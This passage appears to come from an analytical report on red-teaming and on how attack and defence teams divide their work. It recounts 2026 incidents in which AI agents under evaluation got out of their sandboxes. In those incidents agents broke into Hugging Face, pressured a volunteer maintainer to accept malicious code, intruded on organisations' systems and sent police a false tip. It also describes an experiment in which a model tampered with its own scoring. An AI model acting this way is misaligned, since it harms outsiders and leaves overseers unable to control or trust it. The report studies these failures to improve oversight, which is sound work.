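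Vendors do refer to recognised lists of risks. Dreadnode links its findings to OWASP's ten main risks for language-model applications and to NIST's risk framework, and CyCraft Technology's XecART service produces compliance reports based on OWASP, ISO, NIST and financial regulators' guidelines. OWASP says the 2026 edition of its list had more than 10,000 downloads in 48 hours. A shared list makes reports easier to compare because they use the same names for the same weaknesses. But a vendor can link its findings to OWASP's list without passing any test itself, so the buyer still has to ask for a sample report and have someone competent read it.

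## What incidents and experiments show about dividing the work

In the summer of 2026, two AI developers and a British government institute found that AI agents they were testing had acted against real organisations. Their reports date the main events, so readers can see who was watching, who noticed and who told the victims.

Most of the tests were cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model attacks a mock target so that staff can measure what it could do for a criminal. The testers switch off the filters used in the public versions because they would hide the model's full ability. In most of the incidents, an agent that could not finish its task in the intended way found another route, sometimes outside the test.

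### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI ran its evaluation, ExploitGym, in "sandboxes", test environments that it meant to isolate from the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in these tests broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The technical report by OpenAI shows that staff had seen warning signs well before that:

- In late May, an internal team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission.
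- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, but the on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop the test.
- On 5 July, after a shared software service had crashed, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of it. They took it offline and made repairs, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.
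- On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data.
- On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July it found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and told Hugging Face, and on 21 July it told the public.

More than three weeks passed between the first security alert and the end of the tests. The 19 July alert concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own network, so OpenAI found the Hugging Face break-in while investigating something else. Hugging Face had already seen the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation and might have worked out the source anyway. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring also failed to alert the researchers running the evaluation.

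Responders knew about the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not realise that it existed or why it mattered. Outside red-teamers had complained in interviews that nothing came of their findings. Here the same thing happened between defenders inside one company during an emergency.

OpenAI's explanation is that the agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into either of its existing categories, safety incidents and security incidents. Its new procedure will specify which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who can pause or end a test. On 27 June the test continued because nobody saw a reason to stop it. Serious alerts now page staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

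OpenAI also invited outsiders to investigate. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They concentrated on 7 to 13 July, and according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, OpenAI set the terms and limited the scope to that week. The decision of 27 June fell outside the main period of the investigation, so METR could describe in detail how the agents behaved but was not in a good position to explain why people had let them carry on.

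OpenAI's report covers the earlier weeks but doesn't explain that decision either. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the report contains little reflection on decision making or safety culture. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

METR's three investigators didn't have time to read about all of the roughly 1,200 agents that had taken part in the break-in, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but was not confident that it would have caught them. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, told reporters that the analysis was "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning.

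California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The alerts of June and early July look relevant to that claim. OpenAI might answer that it could not have foreseen such an attack, since it describes the incident as the first known case of a group of agents attacking without authorisation.

### One hour at the AI Security Institute

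The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests developers' models as an external evaluator. In July 2026 it was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them across 122 runs. It had given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would.

In 10 of the runs, agents took actions on the live internet that AISI had not authorised. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a real open-source project, partly by pressuring its volunteer maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

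According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July, and within minutes the team running the evaluation began to review the agent's actions. Within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines. AISI later notified GitHub, which hosts the project, and other people affected, and published its account on 4 August.

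Like OpenAI, AISI had separate evaluation and security teams, and they worked together immediately. However, its staff had an easier decision than OpenAI's did on 27 June. They saw harmful activity aimed at outsiders, whereas OpenAI's responders had seen noisy activity from a hacking test inside the company's own network. The alert was also late. The agents had begun exceeding their limits on 25 July, and someone outside the institute rejected the malicious code.

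AISI partly blames its own set-up. Nobody had built monitoring for the evaluation itself, so its security team caught the traffic through general monitoring. AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It now requires staff to justify internet access each time, and is building monitors that can block an action during a test.

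### Anthropic's old records

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to review its own past tests. Nine days later, Anthropic reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The tests ran in an environment operated by an outside partner. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left that environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

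The first search missed a fourth incident, an intrusion in January 2026. Anthropic found it about seven months later, in August, because it was collecting records to share with METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, the logs of what its models had done.

The partner built the environment, Anthropic supplied the model, and neither noticed that the test was online. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the rules that Anthropic has since asked every organisation testing its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow. Partners should run tests without internet access by default and check the configuration before each evaluation. They should state in the prompt what the model may and may not do, and have a monitor that ends any run that breaks those limits and alerts a person. The rules don't specify whether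 the partner or Anthropic should answer alerts at night.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) made a second set of cases public on 9 October. Claude models had taken actions they should not have on real websites, including some run by American government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less severe than the break-ins and described their real-world impact as "minimal".

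One incident was a false tip to the Philadelphia police. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It came to a page about an unsolved murder and submitted a form claiming that the sender might have information. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the model's instructions ruled out logging in or sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms.

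According to the police statement reported in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model had sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police had not known about it, because their website had marked it as spam and no investigator ever saw it. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

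Anthropic ended the automated process that had sent the tip, and cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. On the day the report came out, the Trump administration said AI companies must now notify the people affected by such incidents (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). Until then, Anthropic and the other testers had largely decided for themselves when to tell outsiders.

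| Case | Who ran the test | Who noticed | Time until the testers knew | When the testers told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI | Hugging Face, then OpenAI's security staff | 9 days from the first break-in | The same day |
| Open-source project | AISI | AISI's security team; the maintainer had refused the code | Up to 3 days | Before AISI's report of 4 August |
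| Break-ins during partner's tests | An outside partner, with Anthropic's models | Anthropic, searching old records | About 7 months in the longest case | By the time Anthropic published each case |
| False police tip | Anthropic | Anthropic; a spam filter had already stopped the tip | 72 days | 9 days after discovery |

### Was anyone defending the tests?

One reading of these cases is that evaluation teams ran attacks and no blue team had the job of watching them. All three organisations have admitted something close to this.

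AISI had no monitoring designed for its evaluation. Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in a company-wide effort that began in April, but later wrote that "what this work missed was evaluations". It had watched some high-risk tests live, but mostly ran automated checks on a sample of records afterwards. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it had aimed them mainly at agents that write code for its staff, and less at research tests. With hindsight, OpenAI estimates that its present monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

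This reading fits OpenAI's case only in part. OpenAI had defenders, who traced the first alert to the right test on the day it arrived. They lacked either the authority to stop the test or a good enough reason to use it. A test that measures hacking is supposed to produce signs of hacking, so the alert may have looked routine. Anthropic has had a similar problem with the exercises it uses to train models. Its automated monitors flagged some as faulty, but human reviewers wrongly dismissed the warnings as false alarms.

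In the tests of European banks, the control team can tell whether an odd event is part of the exercise. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have had that role in June. The researchers knew the purpose of the test and the responders knew what was happening on the network, but OpenAI does not identify anyone in its account who knew both and was responsible for stopping the test. OpenAI's new rules on who can end a test come close to creating a control team, and so does Anthropic's advice to give the monitor a description of the test's scope.

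The police tip fits the reading worst. Haiku was not playing an attacker, and Anthropic had allowed it to visit real websites, so a security analyst would have seen a permitted program filling in a public form. The live monitor that Anthropic introduced in August looks for attempts to escape from a test or for unexpected internet access, so it would probably have found nothing wrong either. Better instructions, which are the test designer's job, would have been more useful. Another of the October cases happened outside any evaluation, when a model that an Anthropic researcher was using for ordinary work accessed data for which a state agency charges a fee.

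### The rival reading

On the rival reading, the containment was too weak, and rearranging the teams would not have saved it. The events of early July support this. OpenAI's responders found the compromised service on 5 July and closed the routes they knew about before the tests resumed. Within days, agents had found a different, previously unknown flaw in the same software. The break-in still happened even though the defenders had done much of a blue team's job.

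The other cases also have technical explanations. Anthropic says it relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and that layer was missing in its partner's tests. When it searched recent evaluations run in its own sandboxes, it found that models had used some configuration mistakes, but none had broken through the boundary to reach outside resources that were off limits. Anthropic did not routinely watch those tests live either. If the search was reliable, stronger isolation did more to prevent harm than closer monitoring.

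Badly designed tasks contributed too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and some may be impossible. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. AISI found that a mistake in its prompt had sometimes led the agent to believe its task had no permitted solution. AISI and Anthropic now want testers to check beforehand that a task is solvable.

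After the incident, OpenAI also measured how often a model tried to compromise systems during ExploitGym, first with the bare set-up that researchers use and then with the instructions and software of its public products. In some comparisons, the rate was more than 100 times lower with the product set-up. OpenAI describes the results as preliminary, but they suggest that a company could prevent many such actions without changing anyone's job.

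Instructions have limits, however. AISI replayed its own incident for an October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, and found that telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real and unrelated person did not lower its attack rate. This doesn't necessarily conflict with OpenAI's result, because OpenAI told the model to stay within bounds, while AISI added a fact about the target, and the models were different.

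Weak containment is the better explanation of how the incidents began, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI's tests continued for weeks after the first alert, or why Anthropic needed seven months to find a break-in that was in its own records. Those delays had to do with who read the alerts and logs, and what those people could do about them.

The two explanations also overlap, because someone has to test the containment itself. Anthropic now asks its partners to have the model try to break out of the sandbox before an evaluation, under close supervision and without internet access. OpenAI is developing automated red-teaming of its research environments. Both are red-team jobs with an unusual target, the laboratory's own test equipment. Japan's guide and OWASP's cover attacks on the AI system that a company builds or uses, but not the safety of the tester's equipment.

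None of the reports can show how much each cause contributed. They describe tests that went wrong, and there is no matching record of tests that had their own defenders, so nobody can compare the failure rates. In July, METR urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the worst, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Such logs would allow the comparison if they also recorded who was watching each test.

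### Experiments on the teams themselves

None of the studies discussed here, in AI or in ordinary cybersecurity, compared separate attack and defence teams with a joint team on the same system and measured which arrangement left it safer.

None of the closest experiments compared ways of dividing the work. Anthropic's exercise with the hidden goal compared blue teams that had different access to the model, but all of them were separate from the red team. The violet teaming workshop had no comparison groups. OpenAI trained GPT-Red and its defender models together, which amounts to purple teaming between programs, but it did not report a version in which the two sides trained separately.

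Anthropic's experiment after its summer incidents also studied the model. Researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 exercises in which models had cheated, or could have. In simulations, that model attacked imaginary companies and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. This is good evidence that faulty training exercises make models more dangerous, so the staff who check those exercises have a part in defence. But the experiment can't show whether they should belong to the red team, the blue team or neither.

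A company could test this directly by giving copies of one product to red and blue pairs, with the same hours and tools, and deciding by lot which pairs work side by side and which exchange only written reports. After the repairs, new attackers who had met neither side would try to break each copy. The company would measure how often they succeeded, how long the repairs took and how many honest users the new guardrails turned away. The trial would need dozens of pairs, because two findings by the same people are not independent evidence about a way of organising work. Few companies have that many red-teamers, and results from students might not apply to professionals.

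The outside attackers are essential to the design. Defences that do well against a fixed set of attacks often fail against attackers who adapt to them, so a blue team needs a red team close enough to attack each repair. Nobody did this for the retailer's refund filter. But two teams that have worked together for months may end up defending only against the attacks that their own red team likes to use. The bank tests avoid some of this by keeping the teams apart at first and bringing them together afterwards. That order is reasonable to copy, though it rests on the experience of regulators and testers, and nobody has shown by experiment that it works better.
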